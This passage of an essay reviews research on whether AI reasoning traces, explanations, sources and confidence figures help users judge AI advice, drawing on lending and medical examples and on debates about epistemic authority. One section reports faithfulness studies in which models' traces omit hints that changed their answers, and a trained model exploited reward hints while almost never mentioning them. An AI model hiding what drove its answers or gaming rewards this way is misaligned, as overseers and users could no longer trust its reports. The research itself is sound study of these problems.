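A reasoning trace combines several of these effects, because it is fluent and orderly, comes from a model that developers have trained, and reads like someone thinking. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that developers should not present traces to users as reasons for an answer.

A trace, the intermediate text a model produces before its final answer, gives the model extra room for computation, which improves accuracy and makes the output easier to steer and moderate. The text can do all this without being an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. Users often don't see the full text. They may see a summary by a smaller model, or just a status label such as "analysing".

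The wording of a trace suggests a mind at work, for instance when it includes a retraction of an earlier assumption. Lack and colleagues think this makes deference to the system possible but isn't enough to make people defer. Everyone accepts that other people think, yet few would let a random stranger calculate a drug dose. On their account, people defer when they also believe that the source knows more than they do, and decades of claims that machines are objective, or better than doctors, have encouraged that belief about AI.

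Lack and colleagues compare this with a coffee machine that brews on time only half the mornings, whose owner soon learns how far to trust it. They think a chatbot's language encourages users to rely on its text, even though users could also check its answers against the world. They cite research in which fewer than 1% of people who saw Google's AI summaries clicked through to check a source. They also cite a study in which some clinicians saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that the model must know something they did not.

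Human-like wording may also lead people to trust a system beyond the tasks it has been tested on successfully. A model that detects pneumonia on chest scans may be poor at detecting rarer conditions. A human doctor who is skilled at one task usually has broader ability, and a user who thinks of the model as a reasoner may assume the same of it.

The paper reports no experiment of its own, and much of the evidence it cites concerns other kinds of explanation. Its account makes the testable prediction that a trace should increase deference much less when users have no reason to think the system superior to themselves. User studies are needed to find out whether traces make users follow more wrong advice. The abstract recommends actively discouraging developers from asking models for user-facing reasons. The conclusion is less strict. It recommends caution in general and active limits in high-stakes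 settings until researchers can show that traces are faithful, useful and help people reject wrong answers. The conclusion's position is easier to defend because it specifies evidence that could change it.

### Testing whether a trace is faithful

Researchers can test part of the faithfulness question without looking inside the model. They ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the hint probably caused the switch, so they check whether the trace mentions the hint. If it doesn't, the trace has probably left out something that influenced the answer. A model's answers vary a little between runs, so a careful test also allows for switches that would have happened without the hint.

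Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early version in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one condition, they gave the models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. This and similar cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on 13 reasoning tasks, and the models' explanations almost never mentioned the cues. In one example, a model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. It correctly explained that such shots are part of football when there was no cue, but when cued towards the wrong answer, it said that the phrase was not common in football and probably belonged to another sport.

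Those models wrote out their steps because the prompt told them to. Later reasoning models are trained to produce long traces, which researchers hoped would be more faithful. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. Some were innocent, such as a user's suggestion, and others were suspicious, such as a message implying that someone had obtained the answer through unauthorised access. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than traces that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that a trace is faithful.

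The same researchers also trained a model in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and the model earned a reward for choosing that answer. The model learned to exploit the hint in over 99% of cases. In five of the six settings, it mentioned the hint in its trace less than 2% of the time.

Other results are more favourable. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described the influence of a hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Anthropic's figure for R1 was 39%, which shows how much the result depends on which hints researchers use and what they count as a mention. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that when a hint was too complicated for the model to use without written steps, the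 trace almost always showed the model using it.

This suggests that traces are least reliable about influences that require no step-by-step reasoning. Many of the influences that a user or an applicant would want to know about are of this kind, since a system can be influenced by a user's stated opinion or an applicant's age without writing out any steps. The test covers only influences that researchers think to plant, and a trace that omits a hint may still be accurate about the rest. All these percentages are for models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better or worse.

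### Whether users can check the argument anyway

Defenders of explanations can reasonably reply that a user can check a supporting argument whatever produced it, as with the proof about odd numbers. Similarly, a reader who knows football can see that the second explanation in the Rooney example is wrong without knowing anything about the cue.

A reader who knows nothing about football can't do this, which is the first problem with the reply. People often ask for advice because they don't know the subject. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) reviews earlier studies and reports that plausible advice can lead people to trust incorrect information, especially when they have little prior knowledge, and that explanations do little to improve performance when users know little about the field.

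The reply also depends on users being able to check the facts as well as the logic. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment in which people judged news headlines with an AI system's help. Deceptive explanations persuaded them more than honest ones did, and made them believe false headlines more than a wrong label alone did. They found explanations less credible when the reasons didn't logically support the system's verdict. So people do seem to check whether a reason fits the conclusion, but they have more trouble spotting a false reason that fits, which takes outside information that the explanation doesn't supply.

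As an adviser's arguments for wrong answers become more convincing, a convincing argument becomes weaker evidence that the adviser is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that an adviser is right in 80 of 100 cases, and that a user finds its argument convincing in 95% of the cases where it is right and 30% of those where it is wrong. She is convinced in 76 right cases and 6 wrong ones, so when she is convinced, the adviser is right about 93% of the time. If training improves the arguments for wrong answers so that she finds 90% of them convincing, the number of wrong cases rises to 18. The adviser is then right only about 81% of the time when she is convinced, barely more than the 80% she could have assumed before reading the argument. The training that Wen and colleagues studied pushes in this direction, because it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted.

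She can still do better by examining individual arguments closely, though this takes time. An expert with an hour to spare could find the flaw despite the selection problem. But because of that problem, an argument's persuasiveness is little reason to believe it.

The reply can fail for the person affected even when the argument is sound. Suppose a bank tells a loan applicant that her job is unstable, which is true, but her age is what lowered her score. Neither she nor the loan officer has any reason to suspect discrimination.

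## The case for relying on a tested adviser one does not understand

People who doubt that explanations help can still think it sensible to follow an adviser if somebody has tested it properly. Most people believe a thermometer without knowing how it works, and some philosophers extend this attitude to AI. They hold that a person may depend on a source when she has good reason to think it reliable, even if nobody understands how it reaches its results.

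Durán and Formanek developed a version of this view for computer simulations, called computational reliabilism. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, summarises it before arguing against it. Scientists may rely on a simulation that is too complex to follow if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. Their evidence can include checks on the program and its output, tests of whether the results are robust, the history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. A bank could collect similar evidence about a credit model by testing it on past loans, making small changes to applications, checking its record elsewhere and asking credit specialists to review it. A loan officer still would not learn from this evidence why the model recommends refusing a particular applicant.

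### Replacing one's own reasons

Suppose the officer would approve an application but a well-tested system recommends refusal. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, adapting an idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, holds that an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons rather than be added to them. According to *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of the debate (Jäger 2022), a source roughly counts as an authority for her if a person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing it than by working the question out herself. According to Baril's review of Zagzebski's book, also called *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so an adviser presumably doesn't need a mind to be one.

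In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, Zagzebski (2017) explains that the replaced reasons stop counting only on questions within the authority's scope and can still support other beliefs. A loan officer who distrusts irregular earnings would set that distrust aside when deciding whether this loan will be repaid, but she could still draw on it to advise the applicant on how much to save. Authority can also lapse. If a doctor whose advice used to be sound tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating her as an authority.

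The main argument for replacing one's own judgement with an adviser's is that the adviser has a better track record. If it is right more often than a person is, she does best by matching its answers, and any compromise between its judgement and hers makes her less accurate. In an invented example, an officer is right in 70 of 100 cases and the system in 90. Each case has two possible answers, and the two judgements are independent, meaning that the officer is no more or less likely to be right when the system is.

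| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 63 | 7 |
| Officer wrong | 27 | 3 |

The officer and the system disagree in 27 + 7 = 34 cases, and the system is right in 27 of those, or about 79%. If the officer always follows the system, she gets 90 cases right. If she sticks to her own view in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she gets 80 right.

Overriding the system helps only if she can pick out disagreements in which she is more likely than the system to be right. Her confidence is useful for this only if she feels surer when she is right. The odds start at 27 to 7 in the system's favour, so she needs evidence about the case that is nearly four times as likely to turn up when the system is wrong as when it is right. Suppose she discovers that the system has read a monthly salary as an annual one. If she finds such mistakes in half of the disagreements where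 the system is wrong and in 5% of those where it is right, the chance that it is right falls from 79% to about 28%, and she should override it.

Real judgements are rarely independent, because the same forged payslip may mislead both an officer and a system. But with these accuracy rates the conclusion still holds. If the system's ten errors all fall in cases the officer gets right, the system is still right in 30 of their 40 disagreements, or 75%. If the officer shares all ten errors, the system is right every time they disagree.

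The argument for deferring is weaker when the adviser is only slightly more accurate. Jäger remarks that we would not normally treat someone who is right 80% of the time as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. If their judgements are independent, the more accurate of the two is right in only about 53% of their disagreements, so even weak evidence about the particular case could change which of them is more likely to be right.

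### Weighing the adviser's judgement with one's own

The rival view is that an authority's judgement should count heavily but alongside a person's other reasons. In the same table, when the officer and the system agree, they are right in 63 of 66 cases, or about 95%. When they disagree, the system is right 79% of the time. An officer who has replaced her own reasons with the system's judgement would be 90% confident in both situations, which is too low when they agree and too high when they disagree.

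This affects what she should check but not what she should choose, because she has only two answers to choose from and the system's is the better bet either way. Seven of the system's ten errors are among the 34 disagreements, so a bank that can re-examine a third of its cases should start there, but it can identify those cases only if its officers still form their own opinions.

Defenders of replacement answer that an authority has probably taken a person's reasons into account already, so adding them would count them twice. Jäger finds it far from clear how to spell out this objection. One way is to appeal to shared errors. If the officer and the system both look mainly at existing debt, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and their agreement will be weaker evidence that they are right. Once the officer shares more than about three-quarters of the system's errors, a recommendation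 she agrees with is no more likely to be right than the system's recommendations in general. The value of weighing depends on how much her information differs from the system's.

Authorities also don't know everything. Jäger describes an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye one evening, and a layperson who looks up at a clear sky and sees nothing. Constantin and Grundmann, who defend replacement, accept that the layperson may use her own observation here, because her method is at least as good as the astronomer's and the question has therefore left the astronomer's area of authority. Jäger replies that by this reasoning the astronomer would also lose her authority if the layperson did see the comet, which is odd. Both sides let the layperson trust her eyes, and both would presumably let the officer act on the misread salary.

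Some philosophers take positions in between. Lackey (2016), in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, argues that neither adding an authority's reasons to one's own nor replacing one's own with them works as a general policy. Keren (2014), in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, agrees with Zagzebski that authority replaces one's own reasons, but thinks her justification, borrowed from political authority, fails because believing differs from obeying. The moderate critics whom Jäger describes allow replacement in some cases, such as when a person is clueless and knows the authority is highly reliable. This seems right for a patient who has no opinion about her scan, because she has nothing to weigh.

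Jäger also objects that replacing one's own reasons with an authority's leaves no room for understanding. A good teacher wants pupils to see which of their reasons were good and where they went wrong, rather than simply adopt hers. A bare recommendation gives them little to learn from. That lack is a drawback of the reliability view, but only for people who want to learn the subject. A patient who wants to know whether she has pneumonia may be content to leave radiology to others.

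### Following an AI by default

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies this dispute to AI systems. Lange accepts that some of them could be epistemic authorities even if they have no beliefs, because what matters is being in a better position to judge. Replacement looks even more attractive for these systems than for people, since a narrow, well-tested system does not get tired and has no career to protect.

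Lange nonetheless rejects replacement and thinks that AI makes its familiar problems worse. Users may assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered everything they know. Hesitation or contradiction can warn them that a human expert may be wrong, but many AI systems show no such signs. And a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis has no other reasoning to replace it. The point about hesitation applies better to an image classifier than to a chatbot, which can easily write that it is unsure. But it is hard to know whether a chatbot's expressions of doubt have anything to do with its accuracy.

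Under Lange's alternative, the system's output adds to the user's reasons without replacing them. In practice, the user follows a system that qualifies as an authority unless she has one of four grounds for not doing so.

| Ground for holding back | Example in lending | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The question is outside the system's validated domain | A farm loan, when the test cases were all salaried borrowers | A description of the test cases |
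| Evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors | Frequent wrong refusals of seasonal workers | Error rates for separate groups |
| A comparably reliable person or system disagrees | A senior underwriter would approve | A second opinion |
| The user has reasons the system plausibly did not consider | A letter confirming a new job | A list of the system's inputs |

This is closer to replacement than Lange's description suggests. When none of the four grounds applies, the user simply defers, and her ordinary doubts about the applicant make no difference. Zagzebski limits an authority to its scope and allows people to withdraw their trust. She and Lange would often recommend the same action, and they differ mainly in how much attention they ask of the user while things are going well. Lange wants the user to keep looking for exceptions, partly so that she keeps the skill of finding them.

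The right-hand column (the lending examples are not Lange's) also shows how little the user needs to understand. She doesn't need to know how the system combines income with debt, but she does need to know what information it receives, because otherwise she can't tell whether her letter adds anything new. This takes more understanding than trusting a black box, but much less than defenders of explanations ask for. The last ground is the weak one, since almost anyone who disagrees with a system can think of something it may have missed. By the disagreement calculation, evidence of that kind should count only if it is much more common when the system is wrong than when it is right.

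Lange thinks few current AI systems qualify as authorities. A system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, ongoing reliability checks and a way for users to notice when an exception applies. Medical imaging systems with a narrow task and rigorous clinical testing come close. General chatbots have a further problem because people can ask them about anything, and a user can hardly tell whether her question is outside the validated domain if nobody has defined that domain.

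### Who answers for an opaque system

Koskinen objects that computational reliabilism leaves out accountability. Scientists cannot repeat all of their colleagues' work and often lack the expertise to check it, so they trust each other. This trust differs from reliance on a tool because it can be betrayed and not just disappointed, as the philosopher Annette Baier put it. A scientist trusts her colleague not to fake data or work carelessly, and can hold him responsible if he does.

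Trusting an instrument used to mean trusting the people who made it. People who cross a bridge trust its engineers and builders, and a biologist who can't explain her microscope trusts its designers. Somebody understood the instrument and could answer for it. Koskinen argues that this is no longer true of many AI systems. She uses Paul Humphreys's term "essential epistemic opacity" for processes that humans, given their limits, cannot fully know. If not even the developers know everything relevant about how a system produces its results, nobody can take full, informed responsibility for it, and the chain of trust ends in something that can't be trusted in this sense.

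Her example of what can go wrong is a small, brightly coloured patch designed by Tom Brown and colleagues. When someone photographs a scene containing the patch, image classifiers label the picture a toaster, whatever else is in it. The reason isn't entirely clear. Developers who know about the patch can take it into account, but a scientist using the classifier can't rule out similar weaknesses that nobody has found yet. The scientist would notice if it labelled a seagull a toaster, but could easily miss a less obvious mistake.

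Koskinen also considers treating a scientist and her AI system as one extended agent, with the scientist accountable for the whole. Some accounts of extended agency require the human to be able to notice when the process goes wrong, which she can't reliably do with the AI system. Other accounts drop this requirement, but then it isn't clear that anyone should trust the combined agent.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen sets too high a standard by assuming that people can take full responsibility for a system only if they fully understand how it works inside. Peters proposes that it is enough to be able to design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Parents are responsible for the damage their three-year-old causes, even though they do not fully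 understand why he does what he does. Researchers do not fully understand their own thinking either, so if responsibility required such understanding, they could not take responsibility for their own conclusions.

The comparison with researchers is better than the one with parents because it concerns whether to believe what someone says. A parent who pays for a window their child broke accepts liability, but this gives nobody a reason to believe the child. Science copes with opaque human minds through training, peer review and replication, and Peters argues that developers and independent auditors can provide similar controls for AI. Peters also warns that Koskinen's standard could let companies avoid responsibility by saying that nobody understood the product well enough to bear it.

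This reply works only where the controls exist, and Peters concedes that they may not yet be as comprehensive or powerful as those for human researchers. Developers and scientists still need to agree on performance measures and procedures for auditing models. Peters's disagreement with Koskinen is therefore partly about timing. She says no satisfactory account of trust in AI-based science currently exists, and Peters describes what people would have to set up to make such trust reasonable.

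Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, answers her with the case of AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Nobody can fully explain how it arrives at a prediction. Ortmann argues that scientists can rely on such a system without trusting it, provided they have compelling empirical evidence that it is reliable for the task and trustworthy researchers have tested it properly. This still requires an accountable person, as Koskinen does, but makes that person accountable for evaluating the system rather than designing it. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) compatibly holds that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, and gives up the claim that such knowledge can never be strongly opaque.

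Protein structure prediction is a favourable case, because laboratories can determine structures by experiment and compare them with the predictions. Lending is harder to test. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it has direct evidence about the system's recommendations to approve and very little about its recommendations to refuse. The people who evaluate the system may also work for the company that sells it. A loan officer who wants to rely on the test results needs to know who produced them and what they could observe.

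### What performance figures add

If the case for relying on an adviser rests on its record, the record is the obvious thing to disclose. It is usually reported as accuracy, the share of recommendations that turn out right. A user can compare the system's accuracy with her own, as in the disagreement calculation, but accuracy is an average over all cases. Suppose a system is right in 90% of 1,000 cases, made up as follows.

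| Type of case | Number of cases | Right recommendations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Rare | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

An officer who is right 70% of the time on both types of case, and who knows only the 90% figure, will sensibly follow the system in every case, which is a mistake on the rare ones. If her judgements are independent of the system's within each type, the system is right in 89% of their disagreements on common cases but only 26% on rare ones. If she knows the separate figures for each type, she can follow the system on common cases and her own judgement on rare ones. She gets 855 + 70 = 925 right instead of 900, and all the gain goes to people in the rare group.

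Without the breakdown, those people bear 55 of the system's 100 errors while making up a tenth of the cases. An applicant who hears that the bank's system is 90% accurate can't tell this from the figure. If the rare cases are people with seasonal earnings and she is one of them, the figure is true but misleads her about how likely the system is to be right in her case.

Breaking the figures down by group has limits. A score of 45 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 35% to 55%, and with only 20 test cases the margin would be more than 20 points either way. Small groups therefore need more test cases than a random sample usually gives them. Testers also have to think of checking seasonal workers separately. An applicant belongs to several groups at once, and if the system does well on nurses and badly on seasonal workers, neither figure is enough to decide how far to trust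 it about a nurse who works only in winter.

A confidence figure for each recommendation is meant to do better. It has to be well calibrated, but calibration across all cases isn't enough. A system that gave every recommendation in the table 90% confidence would be perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence in the rare cases would be twice as high as it should be.

Confidence figures also need to separate the more reliable answers from the less reliable ones. Suppose two systems are each right in 80 of 100 cases. One gives every answer 80% confidence. The other gives 50 answers 98% confidence and gets 49 of them right, and gives the remaining 50 answers 62% confidence and gets 31 right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second shows the user which cases need more care. If she follows it on the 50 high-confidence cases and decides the rest herself with about 70% accuracy, she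 gets about 49 + 35 = 84 cases right.

This depends on her being better than the system at the cases that are hard for it. If she gets only 60% of them right, her total is 49 + 30 = 79, one fewer than if she had followed every recommendation. Her discernment would still be about 42 points if her judgements on those cases were independent of the system's, compared with zero for someone who follows everything. Good confidence figures can therefore make people more selective about which advice they follow without improving their decisions.

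### Whether people use the figures

People respond to a stated accuracy figure. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, had participants predict the outcomes of speed dates, then showed them a model's predictions and let them revise their own. How often people switched to the model's answer depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed, and the observed accuracy could change how much the stated figure mattered. It is reasonable to take observed accuracy into account, since a model may do worse in use than in testing. But one overall figure applies equally to every recommendation, so it can change how much people rely on a system without helping them find its errors.

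In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people to predict, with a model's help, whether someone's income was above a threshold. Showing the model's confidence helped people adjust their trust from case to case, but this was not enough to improve their decisions. The researchers suggest that people can make up for the model's errors only if they have knowledge that the model lacks.

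People tend to follow a system more when it states high certainty, as the 2026 experiment on varied explanations also found. This helps them only if the certainty is well founded. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that poorly calibrated confidence made people's reliance less appropriate and their decisions worse, and that people had trouble noticing the poor calibration. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants how well calibrated the system was. Participants then detected poor calibration more easily, but they responded by trusting the system too little, and their decisions did not improve.

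This result counts against the idea that full disclosure solves the problem. The participants knew a true and relevant fact about the adviser but could not use it to make better decisions. Warning users that a system is overconfident doesn't tell them which of its confident answers are wrong, and those who can't work that out may discount them all. The bank or the developer could use the test data to fix the calibration before anyone sees the figures, which seems better than asking each officer to correct them in her head.

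Chatbots usually express confidence in words, if at all. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared language models' accuracy with people's estimates of it after reading the models' explanations. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the models' internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is the most encouraging result for confidence displays, although it concerns what people believed about the answers, not what they would have done with them. It also depends on the developer having a good internal measure of confidence and choosing to show it.

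Confidence displays may also affect the user's own judgement, which the weighing view needs as a separate source of information. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's confidence, and that the effect could persist after the AI was no longer involved. A loan officer whose doubts fade whenever the system reports high confidence will disagree with it less often, and her agreement will be weaker evidence that it is right. In the study, immediate feedback on whether decisions were correct reduced the effect, but a loan officer can't get feedback that fast because a borrower may take years to default.

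## Whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong

To test whether explanations help people catch an AI adviser's mistakes, researchers usually give one group the AI's recommendations and another group the same recommendations with explanations, then compare how many correct decisions each group makes. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of this general kind in a meta-analysis, which averages results and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

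People given advice with explanations outperformed people given no advice by 0.52 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76). Most of that benefit seems to come from the advice itself. When Haag compared explained with unexplained advice across 7,706 participants, the explanations added only 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16).

A standard deviation here measures how widely participants' accuracy varies. In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, it was 11.5 percentage points, so 0.52 standard deviations is about six points of accuracy and 0.09 is about one. At 0.09, a typical person with explanations would outscore about 54% of the people without them, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference. The spread varies from study to study, so the one-point figure is only a rough guide.

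Even one point may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which can come from unclear random assignment or from dropping participants after the experiment. In the low-risk studies, explanations added 0.05 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. They added 0.11 where Haag had some concerns and 0.28 where the risk was high. Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero.

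The type of explanation made no clear difference either. The estimated effect was 0.11 for feature weights, 0.07 for similar past cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these figures are too uncertain to rank the three. The average effect does not seem to be small because many large benefits and harms cancel out. Once Haag removed five unusual results, the rest varied only slightly more than expected by chance.

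### How accuracy can rise without better judgement

Haag's results are for accuracy, which can rise while discernment falls, as in the earlier example of 100 cases. To see when this happens, suppose each case has two possible answers and the adviser is right in a share p of cases. A user follows a share r of its right recommendations and a share w of its wrong ones. The user's accuracy is p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w), and their discernment is r − w.

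If explanations only make her more willing to follow advice, whether right or wrong, r and w rise by the same amount, d. Her discernment stays the same, but her accuracy changes by (2p − 1) × d. If the adviser is right 75% of the time, following both right and wrong advice 4 percentage points more often raises her accuracy by 2 points, about twice Haag's average gain. If the adviser is right half the time, her accuracy doesn't change, and if it is right less often than that, her accuracy falls.

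Discernment can also improve without any change in accuracy. If explanations make her follow right recommendations 3 points less often and wrong ones 9 points less often, her discernment improves by 6 points, but her accuracy with the 75% adviser stays the same. So Haag's average is compatible with explanations that improve people's discernment, worsen it or leave it unchanged. To find out which, researchers have to report results for right and wrong advice separately.

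*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was right. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) reported that seeing how a model reached its prediction could make people less likely to notice its large mistakes. One possible reason is that they paid more attention to the model's reasoning and less to the case. A loan officer checking whether the weights on debt and income look sensible may miss a salary with an extra zero.

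*AI Transparency Paradox*, a working paper by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports that explanations did little more than make medical students agree with an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. In the study, 257 students each assessed 15 real cases with advice from GPT-4, which was right 73.4% of the time. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. The effects were largest for students who had been unsure of the diagnosis, who gained 13.8 points when the advice was right and lost 14.4 when it was wrong.

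The paper reports a net gain of 3.2 points, but that appears to count only the cases in which the advice was right (0.734 × 4.3 ≈ 3.2). Subtracting the loss on cases in which it was wrong (0.266 × 4.6 ≈ 1.2) leaves about 1.9 points. In 1,000 cases, that would mean about 32 more correct diagnoses where GPT-4 was right and about 12 fewer where it was wrong. The patients who lose are not the ones who gain, and they may come mostly from one group, like the seasonal workers in the earlier lending example.

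In the used-car experiment, 240 people judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Explanations led them to follow right advice more often but did not measurably reduce how often they followed wrong advice. Only a quarter of the cases involved wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a small reduction.

It also tested a second kind of openness, in which some participants saw separate verdicts based on a car's photographs and on its specifications, as well as the overall recommendation. This raised the share of right advice they followed from 69.8% to 74.7%, but cut the share of wrong advice they overrode from 41.9% to 35.8%.

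The change came from the cars on which the two verdicts agreed. On these cars, participants overrode only 25.0% of the wrong advice when they could see the verdicts, compared with 37.5% when the verdicts were hidden. Agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they were hardly independent opinions. Seeing the verdicts disagree had almost no effect on what participants did.

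Accuracy still rose, from 61.8% with the recommendation alone to 66.9% with both the separate verdicts and the explanations. Anyone who had followed every recommendation would have scored 75%.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Language models usually add a supporting argument to their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested such explanations on 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta advised them. They did not know that it was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

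| What Theta showed | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Discernment starts out negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so the wrong answers often looked more plausible than the right ones. Because Theta was right half the time, accuracy in this experiment equals 50% plus half the discernment figure, so people who saw only the answer got 44.5% right.

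In the study, explanations led people to follow more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. The increase was larger for right answers, but the difference was not reliable. Sources worked better, raising agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers nearly to its original level.

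The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which is not always true of sources that chatbots give. Most people, 189 of the 308, never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the sources.

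Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One said that Brazil had more than two-thirds of South America's population, then gave figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still followed 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues did not insert the contradictions themselves, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

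### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked a similar question about reasoning traces. They gave high-school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for correctly judging which were right.

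One of the five groups of 25 saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw one of the following: R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation that a second model wrote afterwards to defend the answer, or a two-sided explanation, also written afterwards, with arguments for and against the answer.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
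|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In the paper's figures, people distinguished right answers from wrong as well with the full trace as with the two-sided explanation. People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and about the same share of wrong ones. These results don't support the sharp contrast in the paper's conclusion, which is that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong.

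"False trust" in the title means the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, and lowest with the two-sided explanation, at 40.9%. With the trace it was 41.9%. The one-sided explanation was the only display that raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 points, but it raised acceptance of right answers by more.

The sample is too small to establish any of these differences. With 25 people and four wrong answers each, every percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgements. If the judgements are independent, the gap between two discernment figures has a margin of error of roughly 19 points, so even the 15-point gap between the bare answer and the trace could be due to chance. The two-sided explanation looks promising because it lowered acceptance of wrong answers without lowering acceptance of right ones, but it needs to be tested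 in a much larger trial.

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found the one-sided explanation helpful 83.0% of the time and the trace only 56.5% of the time, although only the trace came from R1. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not, but their verdicts were correct less often when they found it helpful (55.8% against 66.7%). This fits Nguyen's worry that people stop looking for flaws once they feel they understand. But participants gave the rating after their verdict, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its answer.

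Letting users ask questions does not obviously stop them from overrelying on an AI adviser. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, had 306 people decide whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided without help, then saw an AI system's advice and could revise their answer. Some explored explanations such as feature weights and counterfactuals on a dashboard, while others got them through a chat. Chat users understood the system slightly better and trusted it more than dashboard users did, but both groups overrelied on it. A chat powered by a language model made overreliance worse. The researchers suspect that an illusion of explanatory depth led people to overestimate what the system could do.

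### Which flaws people notice

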